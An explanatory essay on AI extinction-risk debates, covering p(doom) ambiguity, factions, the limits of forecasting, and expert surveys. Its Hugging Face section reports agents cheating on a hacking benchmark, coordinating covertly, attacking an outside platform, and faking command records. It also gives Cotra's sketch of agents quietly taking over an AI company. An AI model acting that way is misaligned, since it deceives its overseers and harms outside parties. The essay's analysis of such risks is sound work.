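# Epistemic and political features of debates about AI extinction risk

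## What the debate is about and what makes it unusual

The debate about AI extinction risk is about whether artificial intelligence could cause the death of every human being, how likely this is, and what companies and governments should do about it. For a long time, only a small group of people argued that it could happen. One of them, the self-taught theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, has spent two decades arguing that a sufficiently powerful AI would wipe out humanity, according to The Standard's *Doomers and boosters* (2026). In 2023 the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading AI companies, signed a public statement that acknowledged the "risk of extinction from AI", as Kaste reported in *As AI advances, doomers warn the superintelligence apocalypse is nigh* (2025). By September 2026 the question had become central to American politics. The researcher Jacob Coxon resigned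 from Anthropic in protest, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei called for a global slowdown, and President Trump rejected the idea.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) describes two routes from AI to human extinction found in the literature. The first is accident or misuse, such as AI helping a malicious person make a weapon. The most worrying example is a pathogen deadlier than anything in nature. The second, which gets more attention, involves AI systems that pursue goals of their own. According to this argument, developers cannot specify exactly what they want, just as King Midas could not when he wished for everything he touched to turn to gold. Whatever its goal, a system will achieve more of it by staying switched on and acquiring resources, so it has a reason to do both. A system that can improve its own design might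 quickly move far beyond human ability. When people then notice that it is doing the wrong thing and try to correct it, it resists, and by then it is capable enough to succeed.

Alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend, tries to break this chain at the beginning. Sceptics think the chain would break even without this work. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, quoted by Swoboda and colleagues, doubts that a superintelligent system would fail to care about human values, and calls the claim that AI could destroy humanity "very unlikely and speculative".

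### Four outcomes, one number

Much of the public argument runs together four outcomes that differ a great deal.

Extinction means that no humans remain alive. A war that killed 99 percent of humanity would not count as extinction, because some 80 million people would survive. The philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a war of that kind and the death of everyone, and argued that the difference between the second and third is much greater than the difference between the first and second. Pierson and Gibert open *David Thorstad, evidence, uncertainty and existential risk*, an episode of their ethics podcast, with this thought experiment. Some philosophers also distinguish human extinction from the end of all intelligent life that began on Earth. If AI systems killed everyone and went on to build a civilisation, humanity would be extinct but intelligent life would not.

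Existential catastrophe includes extinction and any other permanent loss of humanity's prospects, such as a collapse from which civilisation never recovers or a tyranny that nobody can ever overthrow. Loss of control means that AI systems act in ways that people did not intend and cannot correct. It can be brief and local. In the summer of 2026, swarms of OpenAI's agents (AI programs that carry out tasks by themselves) hacked the software platform Hugging Face without alerting any human, according to NPR's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026), and nobody died. A lasting, worldwide loss of control is an existential catastrophe even if everyone lives. Large-scale harm covers disasters from which humanity can recover, such as mass unemployment or a wave of cyberattacks. The Straits Times' *A normie’s guide to understanding the global AI safety debate* lists such harms alongside human extinction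 as doomsday scenarios, which reflects how people talk about them.

Specialists are not much more careful with their terms. Swoboda and colleagues point out that Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher who warns of the danger, appears to use "catastrophic risk", "extreme risk" and "existential threat" as synonyms in one article. Aidan Gomez, who criticises the focus on such dangers, does much the same with "existential threats", "doomsday scenarios" and "long-term risks". Swoboda and colleagues propose reserving "existential risk" primarily for extinction. This matches what most speakers have in mind, but it leaves no good name for a world in which machines permanently rule living people, an outcome that some of those who worry about AI consider at least as likely as extinction.

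Ambiguity about what counts as an AI catastrophe matters most when people estimate its probability. A person's p(doom) is their stated probability of an AI catastrophe, but different speakers have different catastrophes in mind. Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, has long put the odds of AI "going bad" at roughly 10 to 20 percent, according to The New York Times' *How AI risks are deepening divisions across Silicon Valley and Washington* (2026), but that phrase doesn't specify an outcome.

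As an invented example, suppose someone reaches Musk's upper figure of 20 percent by adding the probabilities of four separate outcomes. They give a 10 percent chance to a disaster that kills millions but from which humanity recovers, 6 percent to AI systems taking lasting control and leaving people alive, 3 percent to AI systems taking lasting control and killing everyone, and 1 percent to a terrorist killing everyone with a pathogen that AI helped design. This person could honestly give a p(doom) of 20 percent if doom means large-scale harm or worse, 10 percent if it means existential catastrophe, 9 percent if it means lasting loss of control, and 4 percent if it means extinction. Someone else who says 20 percent and means extinction thinks extinction is five times as likely as the first person does, but a newspaper would print the same figure for both.

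The period these estimates cover is just as unclear. One speaker means this decade and another means any time in the future. A third gives the probability of doom if somebody builds superintelligence, a system that outperforms humans in every domain. If that speaker says 50 percent and thinks there is a 20 percent chance that anyone builds it this century, that implies a 10 percent chance of doom from superintelligence this century. Musk's figure, as the newspaper reports it, has neither a defined outcome nor a date.

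### Three features at once

Better definitions would clear up much of this, but Raymond Arnold thinks a harder problem would remain. Arnold is a moderator of LessWrong, an online forum whose members try to improve their reasoning and often argue about AI. He described the problem in a short note, *High Stakes Value and the Epistemic Commons*, after keeping it in his drafts for a year. The note appears to date from the second half of 2023, because a reply to it mentions his post on feedback loops, evidently *Feedbackloop-first Rationality*, published that August.

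Arnold describes a question that has confusing evidence and political consequences, and on which humanity's survival may depend. The politics put the people best qualified to debate it in conflict with one another, with billions of dollars at stake. He thinks that because of this confusion and conflict, nobody can be sure what sane thinking about the question would look like, and people have reasons, possibly good ones, to distrust each other's reasoning. The stakes are also too high for people to leave the subject alone, as they usually would.

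The debate combines unclear evidence, financial interests and high stakes. If the evidence were clear, advocates with a financial interest could do little harm, because anyone could check their claims. If nobody had such an interest, honest people could remain uncertain together and wait for more evidence. If little were at stake, they could agree to disagree, which is how most political arguments with unclear evidence end. When all three features are present, each side can attribute the other's view to bias, no available test will show who is right, and waiting may be fatal. Arnold concluded that professional good manners were not sufficient, and neither were the discussion habits of his own forum, which exists to cultivate good ones. He sees the same trouble among people who agree about the danger but disagree even about whether a given safety project does good or harm.

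This is one moderator's impression of his own community. He offered no data, said the note was neither novel nor crisp enough for a full post, and proposed no remedy, because he wanted to lay out the considerations first. A reply to the note makes the moderator's case better than the note does. The reply's writer argued that a community without clear feedback can establish which works are good only by convention and social proof. His remedy was a much stricter demand for empirical evidence, but he admitted that the problem with it was that it would rule out the methods of argument he disagreed with.

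All three features are easy to assert about any quarrel, so each needs a test that a reader can apply.

A question is epistemically unclear when informed people disagree about both the answer and what would count as evidence for it. If two opponents name the same experiment as the one that would change their minds, the question is only unanswered, and somebody should run the experiment. A question is politically contested when its answer shifts money, power or authority among the people debating it. The test is what each participant would gain or lose if the other side's view became law. The test for high stakes, in Arnold's sense, is whether anyone would be around to correct the worst mistake.

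Most hard questions pass one or two of these tests. An unsolved mathematical problem is mildly unclear, since nobody knows the answer and mathematicians may disagree about how much weight to give partial results, but they all accept that a checked proof would settle it. The interpretation of quantum mechanics is more unclear, because physicists disagree about both the answer and whether any experiment could bear on it. Neither question sets one industry against another. In a dispute between a company and a tax authority, both sides have money at stake and argue accordingly, but there are financial records to check, a court will rule, and human survival doesn't depend on the outcome.

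The debate over minimum wages and employment is more like the AI debate. Economists have argued for decades about how minimum wages affect employment and which studies to believe, and employers and unions have an obvious interest in the result. But a government that sets the wage too high can lower it again the next year. A large asteroid on course for Earth would threaten human survival, and countries might well fight over who should pay to deflect it, but astronomers agree on how to measure an orbit.

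AI extinction risk passes all three tests, though the last needs a qualification. Nobody has observed a superintelligence, so the evidence is indirect, and people dispute which indirect evidence counts. Some participants have an obvious interest in the outcome, since a slowdown would cost them a fortune. The stakes are high only to the extent that extinction is a real possibility. Someone who is certain that AI cannot kill everyone sees an ordinary dispute over technology policy. Arnold's description therefore presupposes that extinction cannot be ruled out, though not that the risk is large.

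### Who is arguing

NPR, the American public radio network, published a guide to the factions on 26 September 2026. Those it calls safetyists fear catastrophe, including human extinction. They include Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped to launch modern AI, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. NPR separately lists effective altruists, who aim to maximise humanity's long-term welfare. It says they mostly fund safety research, while safetyists do the research and campaign. This distinction is shaky, since NPR counts Yudkowsky among the altruists. Accelerationists want AI developed as fast as possible for the sake of medicine and prosperity, and their allies on the "tech right", such as the investor Marc Andreessen, add that the United States must stay ahead of China. Critics focused on present harms, such as the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, worry about biased systems, surveillance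 and the power of technology companies, and some regard talk of extinction as a distraction. Populists of the right and the left, notably the former Trump strategist Steve Bannon and Senator Bernie Sanders, want to restrain the industry. A smaller group regards AI as a powerful but normal technology and rejects predictions of both utopia and apocalypse. Finally, some firms build the most advanced systems and also warn about them. Anthropic is the clearest example, and The Standard reports that its opponents call this hypocrisy.

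These groups differ in more than how much they fear extinction. Andreessen and many of the critics of present harms think the risk of extinction is exaggerated, but they want opposite things from regulators. Bannon and Sanders both demanded restrictions on AI at a conference in Washington that September. Sanders wanted an immediate pause, a permanent ban on superintelligence and a treaty with China, whereas Bannon wanted a slower pace, a national regulator and China cut off completely from American technology. Many of the most powerful players also want to believe two stories about AI that call for directly conflicting policies. The Internet Governance Project's *Colliding AI Governance Narratives* (2026) contrasts these stories. In one, the world must act together to slow development down, and in the other, America must race to beat an adversary.

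The number of camps depends on how people are sorted. The New York Times sorted them by how fast they want AI to advance, with an extra category for those whose views had shifted. One was OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, who favoured regulation in 2023, had softened that position by mid-2025 and agreed in September 2026 that development should slow. Schneier's *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* (2023) sorted people by what motivated them: far-future dangers, present harms, revenue or national security. The American Conservative's *How AI Is Splitting the Right* finds three camps on the American right alone. It is therefore hard to infer which laws people would vote for from their p(doom), or the reverse.

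Some people who write guides to the debate also have ties to its participants. Justen's *A guide to the AI tribes*, a primer that began as a talk for new AI journalists, opens by disclosing that the centre for AI journalism where he works gets money from Coefficient Giving, a foundation he describes as a major player in the story. The foundation's founder, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and, according to NPR, is married to one of the company's co-founders.

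## Why the evidence does not settle the probability of extinction

People usually learn to judge probabilities by comparing their forecasts with what happens. A weather forecaster who gives a 70 percent chance of rain sees the next day whether it rained. After a few hundred forecasts, she can check whether it rained on about 70 percent of the days she gave that number. Nobody can check estimates of AI extinction risk this way, because human extinction has never happened and would leave nobody to record it.

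People also learn very little from having survived. Suppose a pessimist puts the risk at 1 percent a year and an optimist puts it at 0.01 percent. Humanity's chance of surviving the next ten years is about 90 percent if the pessimist is right and 99.9 percent if the optimist is. An onlooker who began by giving each estimate a 50 percent chance of being right should raise the optimist's to only 52.5 percent after ten safe years. Some philosophers think even this shift is too large, because anyone able to look back will find that humanity survived, whatever the odds were.

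So the people who estimate the risk get feedback on their methods only from colleagues, who tend to use the same methods. Someone who reasons from analogies and someone who builds mathematical models can both work for thirty years without learning which of them reasons badly.

### Three ways to reach a number

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should not act on any existing estimate of the probability of extinction. They see three ways a forecaster could persuade a sceptic: by counting past cases, by deriving the probability from a tested theory, or by asking the sceptic to trust the forecaster's judgment.

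To estimate a driver's chance of an accident, insurers use the accident rate in a reference class, a set of similar past cases such as drivers of the same age in the same city. The choice of class might change the estimate by 20 percent, which insurers can tolerate. Choosing a reference class is harder for political events. The forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock observed that a Greek exit from the euro would have had no precedent, but that a forecaster could still treat it as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency. For AI, people have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor think that none of these helps with the main uncertainties, which are whether anyone can build a superintelligence and whether people would lose control of it.

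With a good theory, researchers can estimate the probability of an event that nobody has observed. Nobody has recorded an asteroid impact large enough to threaten humanity, but astronomers have observed thousands of small ones and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. Physicists can also use data from nuclear weapons tests to calculate how large an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin agriculture worldwide. AI researchers have no comparable theory. Several have tried to estimate how much computing power human-level AI would need by assuming that it needs about as much as the human brain. Even if that assumption were correct, they could not use it to work out whether people could control such an AI.

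Estimates of the probability therefore depend on judgment, and people's judgments differ enormously, even between groups of experts. Academic papers differ too. *AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on the subject. One speculates that a particular kind of AI system could reduce the risk of an existential catastrophe to about 0.05 percent, while another concludes that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100. Bareis and colleagues worry that the mere use of numbers makes such guesses look objective.

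Comparing track records is not a reliable way to choose between forecasters who disagree, and Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to show why. One forecaster knows the true probability of every event and states it. Her colleague does the same, except that he never goes below 1 percent, so he gives a one-in-a-million event a chance of one in a hundred. They answer different sets of questions, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent. His caution affects only about 1 percent of his answers, so it barely lowers his average score, while luck moves both their scores a great deal. They would need something like 100 million forecasts under one common scoring rule, and a trillion under another, before she had a 95 percent chance of beating him.

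These numbers are so large partly because the two forecasters answer different questions. If both answered the same questions, all about events with less than a 1 percent chance, roughly a thousand questions would be enough. So people could, in principle, measure skill at predicting rare events such as floods or bank failures. But the reference class problem returns, because nobody knows whether someone who is good at predicting floods is also good at predicting what a superintelligence would do.

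Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the existing estimates are too high. People who expect AI to transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. Scoring rules can also raise estimates. Under the logarithmic rule, a forecaster who gives zero probability to something that then happens receives an infinite penalty, while one who overstates rare risks is penalized very little, so an unsure forecaster should round up. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge reasons for underestimation too, but set them aside because, in their view, people who want to restrict AI have to justify their numbers.

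Aryeh Englander, commenting on the essay in AI Snake Oil, the newsletter that published it, questioned Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. He asked how they could be confident about what raises that risk if nobody can estimate it. He accepted their advice that governments should choose policies that do good even if the risk is negligible, but he thought the same policies should also do good if the risk is high.

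Doing nothing also depends on a judgment of the odds. Someone who cares only about average costs and turns down a $1,000-a-year insurance policy on a $500,000 house is betting that the chance of a fire destroying it is below 0.2 percent a year, even if they have never put a number on it. A government that leaves AI companies alone is making a similar bet, though the calculation is much less straightforward when the possible loss is human extinction.

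Another reader of the essay asked what an estimate of the probability should assume about people's behaviour. Astronomers can state the chance of an asteroid strike if nobody tries to deflect it. AI has no such baseline, so it isn't clear what "the risk if nobody does anything" would mean. AI exists only because people build it, and companies try to make their systems controllable whether or not they worry about extinction, because customers want products that follow instructions.

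I think the essay's argument works against anyone who cites a figure of 10 percent as if it were a measurement.

Narayanan and Kapoor prefer to leave AI development unrestricted because they hold that the state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. This principle does not show that the risk is low. Someone who thinks AI companies are imposing a danger on everyone else would instead ask the companies to justify themselves.

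### How the comparison moves the answer

A simple rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace shows how much a probability estimate depends on the reference class. The rule estimates the chance of an event from a short record by taking the number of times it happened plus one, and dividing that by the number of cases plus two. The table applies the rule to several classes, using invented round numbers for the counts of technologies and prophecies.

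| Reference class | Record | Estimated chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| 200 prophecies of the end of the world | None came true | 0.5% |
| 100 important new technologies | None caused extinction | 1% |
| The 20 most transformative of those technologies | None caused extinction | 4.5% |
| Four other human species, including the Neanderthals, that overlapped with *Homo sapiens* | All four died out | 83% |
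| Those four, plus chimpanzees, bonobos, gorillas and orangutans | Four of eight died out | 50% |

None of these percentages is credible. But people who argue about AI make the same comparisons without the arithmetic, and each time they assume an answer to the question in dispute.

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) compare AI with cars, planes and electricity, which became safer because engineers built them, saw what went wrong and fixed it. Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that this can't work for superintelligence, since the first serious failure would kill the engineers. Barnett and colleagues expect a long middle period in which AI systems are strong enough to cause trouble but too weak to defeat humanity. They point to Microsoft, which nobody can easily switch off but which can't take over the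 world either. The comparison with cars and planes therefore holds only if there is such a middle period and people use it to find and fix what goes wrong.

The comparison with displaced species assumes that AI systems will have aims of their own and compete with people for resources both need. Developers train AI systems to be useful, whereas nobody designed Neanderthals. Researchers still disagree about how much *Homo sapiens* contributed to the Neanderthals' disappearance.

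Polemicists often cite failed prophecies. *The Same Prophets Who Sold You Climate Doom*, published by dossier.today, for instance, lumps warnings about AI together with warnings about the climate. A long list of false alarms is a good reason to ask for evidence, but it is a poor way to measure the risk, because if a prophecy of human extinction came true, nobody would be left to record it.

### Six premises and a product

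The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith took a different approach in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, which he made public in 2021. He broke the danger into six premises and gave each one a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones were true:

1. By 2070, it will be possible and affordable to build AI systems that can plan, understand strategy and outperform people at important tasks (65 percent).
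2. People will have strong incentives to build and use them (80 percent).
3. It will be much harder to build systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to use (40 percent).
4. Some of the systems in use will seek power in this way and do enormous damage (65 percent).
5. This will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power (40 percent).
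6. That loss will amount to an existential catastrophe (95 percent).

Multiplying Carlsmith's probabilities for his six premises gives 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95, or about 5 percent. This is an estimate of existential catastrophe, which is broader than extinction. Swoboda and colleagues describe Carlsmith's scenarios as ultimately leading to extinction, but his sixth premise would also cover a future in which people survive under permanent machine control.

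The result is very sensitive to the inputs. If every premise had a probability of 0.9, the product would be about 53 percent, but at 0.5 it would be about 1.6 percent. Someone who thinks each step is very likely can therefore reach an estimate about 34 times higher than someone who thinks each is a toss-up. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his own estimate to more than 10 percent. Raising the two premises he had put at 40 percent to 57 percent would have been enough to do this, and no experiment would have shown either the old or the new probabilities to be wrong.

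Yudkowsky has long objected to calculations of this kind, and calls the mistake the multiple-stage fallacy. A well-known example is from August 2015, when the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to get through to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave Trump a 50 percent chance at each stage, and so about a 2 percent chance of winning the nomination, which Trump went on to win.

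Such a product can come out too low for several reasons. When people estimate the probability of each step, they often forget to assume that the earlier steps have happened. If AI systems have already done enormous damage, for example, people are probably bad at controlling them, which makes the later steps more likely. People also hesitate to write 98 percent when they are nearly sure, and the effect compounds over six steps. Finally, the list covers only one route to catastrophe.

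Multiplying probabilities is a valid method, but the answer depends heavily on who writes the list of steps. Listing the steps needed for survival, instead of those needed for catastrophe, can make catastrophe look likely. If humanity's survival required six separate things to go right, each with a probability of 90 percent, the chance of catastrophe would be 47 percent.

In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an essay contest entry, Bates calculated a risk of about 1.6 percent for a catastrophe from out-of-control AI, but argued that a single average is misleading when the uncertainty about each step is very large. For example, someone might think it equally likely that Carlsmith's premises all deserve a probability of 0.9 and that they all deserve 0.5. Their average risk would be about 27 percent, but they would believe they live in either a very dangerous world or a fairly safe one, without knowing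 which.

### The charge that nothing could refute the argument

If the probability estimates are this uncertain, observations of real AI systems should matter more. Barnett and colleagues, who run the AI company Mechanize, accuse Yudkowsky and Soares of making sure that such observations don't matter. They think a theory about how training shapes AI systems should make predictions about today's systems, and that a theory that only makes predictions about future superintelligences is "functionally unfalsifiable". They do not demand evidence from a superintelligence, which nobody has built.

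Barnett and colleagues' main example is how Yudkowsky and Soares treat friendly behaviour. Millions of people use AI systems every day, and hardly anyone catches one plotting against humanity. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that this is weak evidence, because developers trained the systems to act friendly and many different goals could produce the same behaviour. Barnett and colleagues point out that one could say this about anybody. A coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office might be planning to poison everyone, but nobody should think so without some specific sign of it.

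Yudkowsky and Soares treat misbehaviour by AI systems as evidence for their view. Their examples include a model that resorted to blackmail in a test and xAI's chatbot Grok, which called itself "MechaHitler". They see these as signs of alien drives. Barnett and colleagues see the behaviour as human, since Hitler was human and blackmailers are too. They add that Yudkowsky and Soares failed to foresee language models, or how easily developers would get them to behave well, and then insisted that their theory had been compatible with both all along.

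Defenders of the argument reply that it does make predictions about the years before a catastrophe. It predicts that as AI systems become more capable, they will find ways to score well without doing what people wanted, acquire access they weren't given, and hide what they are doing. Anyone who expected AI to remain a passive tool has already had to revise that view. The defenders admit that an optimist could also expect powerful, independent AI systems and make the same predictions, but think that the outcome will be good. They argue that this is a problem for both sides, because if two theories predict the same events until the final outcome, those events can't favor either one.

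Critics answer that a theory is falsifiable if it rules something out, regardless of what its rivals predict. They are right about the usual meaning of the word, but the defenders are still right that the two theories are tied on the evidence. This doesn't help Yudkowsky very much, because a tie is no reason to be nearly certain of either theory.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises in which an agent must exploit a particular software flaw and retrieve a hidden string of data as proof. OpenAI later invited METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, to work out why some agents had attacked Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) draws on more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts, which included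 the agents' written reasoning.

OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another. But some agents had exercises that were impossible because the flaw could not be exploited, and they began looking for ways to cheat. They noticed traces of other agents in the store from which they all installed software, and turned it into a message board that about 1,200 agents used. Within hours they found a way to generate the correct answer to any exercise. However, they wrongly assumed that the automatic scorer would also check how they had got the answer. They spent days on schemes to fool it, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, mostly to find out how the scorer worked.

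The agents acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack went beyond their assigned tasks. Some risked failing their own exercise so that the others could learn from the attempt. In about 7 percent of the transcripts the investigators evaluated, agents faked part of the record by appearing to run one command while running another.

The investigation had limits. The team spent six days at OpenAI, which could remove non-public information from the report. The investigation did not cover a separate attack on OpenAI's own systems. There was also far too much material to read, so the team relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the hacking. According to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026), team members were not confident they would have noticed if the model had lied to them.

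People who already feared a catastrophe took the incident as confirmation. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, called it "exactly what has been predicted". Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, had expected something much smaller. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), she wrote that compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She suggested that agents could go the rest of the way by setting up a hidden operation inside an AI company, recruiting newer and more capable models, and weakening the company's security until they controlled how it built its next systems.

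Others saw a badly run test. In Stokel-Walker's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* (2026), the cybersecurity professor Alan Woodward said of the system, "It's not gone rogue." He thought it did what it was asked to do, and cheated. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, called the affair "primarily a public-relations story" in Hindustan Times' *‘Primarily a PR story’*. According to Townhall's *New Report Alleges That OpenAI’s Rogue-AI Attack Was Actually a Human Failure* (2026), OpenAI's engineers had switched off safeguards, noticed a model exploiting a weakness and chosen not to step in.

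Woodward and Thickstun both spoke before METR published its findings, and Woodward's account does not fit them well. Nobody had asked the agents to attack Hugging Face, or to sacrifice their own scores for one another. Townhall also describes the 1,200 agents as one model run 1,200 times, whereas the investigators found that several models were involved. The engineers' mistakes are a better point, but they don't favour either side. An optimist can say that better engineers would have prevented the attack, while a pessimist can say that engineers under commercial pressure will always make such mistakes and will one day be testing a much more capable system.

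The psychologist Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the AI industry, was alarmed but did not accept the pessimists' account. In *OpenAI’s disconcerting hack of HuggingFace*, he noted that the system had not set itself any high-level goal and was only trying to cheat on a test, but he still called the attack a wake-up call. After METR's report came out, Marcus and the neuroscientist Anil Seth objected to a viral retelling in which the agents had founded secret "civilizations" (Marcus 2026, *Dwarkesh Patels’s wildly popular but dangerously misleading account*). Describing the agents this way suggests that they have human motives, and so assumes much of what the pessimists need to prove.

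An observation should change people's minds only if it was more likely under one theory than under another. Suppose someone gives a 10 percent chance to the theory that current training methods produce AI systems with dangerous goals. They should raise that to 25 percent if the attack was three times as likely with the theory true as with it false, and stay at 10 percent if it was equally likely either way. Cotra and Woodward disagree about the ratio between those two likelihoods, and nobody has a way to measure it.

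Supporters of both theories can count the attack as a successful prediction. The pessimists had predicted cheating, hidden communication and faked records. But Barnett and colleagues had also named cheating for a high score as one of the most plausible future risks from AI, because existing systems already did it. They also argue that developers get more or less what they train for. This fits the persistence of one model in the test, a version that OpenAI itself called "highly persistent".

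Events over the next few years could distinguish the theories better than the July incident did. If Barnett and colleagues are right, such incidents should become rarer as companies find and fix problems, whereas if Yudkowsky and Soares are right, each fix should last only until the systems are capable enough to get around it. The early signs are discouraging for the optimists. According to CBS News' *The OpenAI-Hugging Face hack was just the beginning, experts say*, OpenAI's agents had set up another message board on an obscure German wiki in May, and outside researchers found its roughly 18,000 messages only months later.

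Even a decline in known incidents would be hard to interpret. Cotra noted that the July agents tried to hide from the scorer but made little effort to hide from people, and that later agents could be better at hiding. Fewer known incidents might mean that companies had solved the problem or that they could no longer detect it. To tell the difference, investigators would need records that the agents could not alter, and the July agents had already learned to fake some of their records.

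## What experts and forecasters estimate, and why they stay apart

Estimates of AI extinction risk rely on people's judgment because there are no past cases to count and no tested theory to calculate from. Since 2016, researchers have surveyed thousands of AI scientists, forecasters with good track records, and small groups of people who disagreed about the risk and spent weeks debating it. These groups' typical estimates range from about 0.1 percent to 20 percent, and debate has hardly changed them.

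### The tournament of 2022

From June to October 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies forecasting and how to improve it, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. About half of its 169 participants were experts on dangers such as AI, nuclear weapons and pandemics. The rest were superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate short-range forecasts, mostly about politics and economics. Participants worked in teams, wrote down their reasons, read other people's and revised their forecasts. FRI offered money for accuracy and for persuasive arguments.

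Participants gave the probability that AI would "cause human extinction or reduce the global population below 5,000" by each of three dates. They also gave the probability of an AI catastrophe, which FRI defined as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results together with FRI, reports these medians:

| Outcome | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
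|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction from AI | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction from AI | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023), experts and superforecasters disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war. The AI experts thought extinction from AI by 2100 was about eight times as likely as the superforecasters did. For extinction from any cause by 2100, the experts' median estimate was 6 percent and the superforecasters' was 1 percent.

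Superforecasters' doubts that very capable AI will arrive this century may explain part of the gap between their estimates and the experts', but not most of it. After the tournament, FRI told participants to assume that by 2070 cheap AI systems would be able to replace human labour entirely, or would transform the economy just as deeply. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225 percent to 1 percent, while the experts' rose from 2 percent to 6 percent, still six times as high as the superforecasters'.

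Only 29 AI experts answered the extinction question, and they were not a random sample of the field. About 42 percent of all the experts in the tournament had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. Fifty-one percent of the experts dropped out, compared with 19 percent of the superforecasters. One commenter on FRI's announcement suspected that specialists who volunteer to debate human extinction with strangers for months are unusually open to strange ideas, and that this trait, more than expertise, produced the high estimates.

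The superforecasters gave low probabilities but did not dismiss the subject. When FRI asked both groups how they would divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to reduce existential risks, both gave AI the largest share.

Four months of discussion changed few minds, even among the most active participants. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, argue that this would be puzzling if the participants had weighed the evidence as probability theory prescribes. They think it makes more sense if people looked for evidence that confirmed what they already believed, and did so more freely the longer it would be before a wrong forecast could embarrass them. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, which fits this explanation but would also fit a sincere belief that the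 danger is decades away.

Some participants blamed the format. They described teams of a dozen mostly anonymous users, hastily written notes, and replies that arrived more than a week late, when they had forgotten their own reasoning. One had wanted to set up calls to discuss the disagreements properly.

### Who was right about the first few years

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. Both the superforecasters and the experts had underestimated AI progress, as FRI reports in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* In July 2025 AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3 percent chance and the experts 8.6 percent. Across four measures of AI progress, the superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability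 of 9.7 percent, and the experts 24.6 percent.

The experts did not keep this advantage on other questions. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, whereas the superforecasters had expected $4.50 and the experts $3.50. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. Individuals in both groups were clearly more accurate than educated members of the public, but they did not beat a simple rule that assumed nothing would change, partly because many of the questions were about unlikely events that did not happen.

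FRI then found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy and their views of the long-term risks. This gives no grounds for dismissing either the more pessimistic experts or the more optimistic superforecasters as poor forecasters in general. The experts did do better on AI, but that result rests on only four measures, and skill on those may not carry over to questions about superintelligence.

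### Eleven sceptics and eleven worriers

The tournament did not establish whether the two sides disagreed or just misunderstood each other. In April and May 2023 FRI tried a more intensive method, an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. It recruited 11 sceptics (nine superforecasters and two AI experts) and 11 experts who were concerned about AI. Staff of Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and members of the effective altruist community had recommended the concerned participants.

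Over eight weeks the participants read background material, debated in writing and talked on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. FRI defined this as extinction, or a collapse that kept either the human population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. The definition excluded a future in which machines permanently ruled a large and prosperous human population.

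The concerned participants' median estimate fell from 25 percent at the start to 20 percent at the end, while the sceptics' median rose from 0.10 percent to 0.12 percent. The debate contributed little to even these small changes. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to pay attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

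*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute's report on the project, tests four explanations for the disagreement. It finds moderate evidence against the idea that the participants disagreed because they had not made an effort or had not understood each other. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well.

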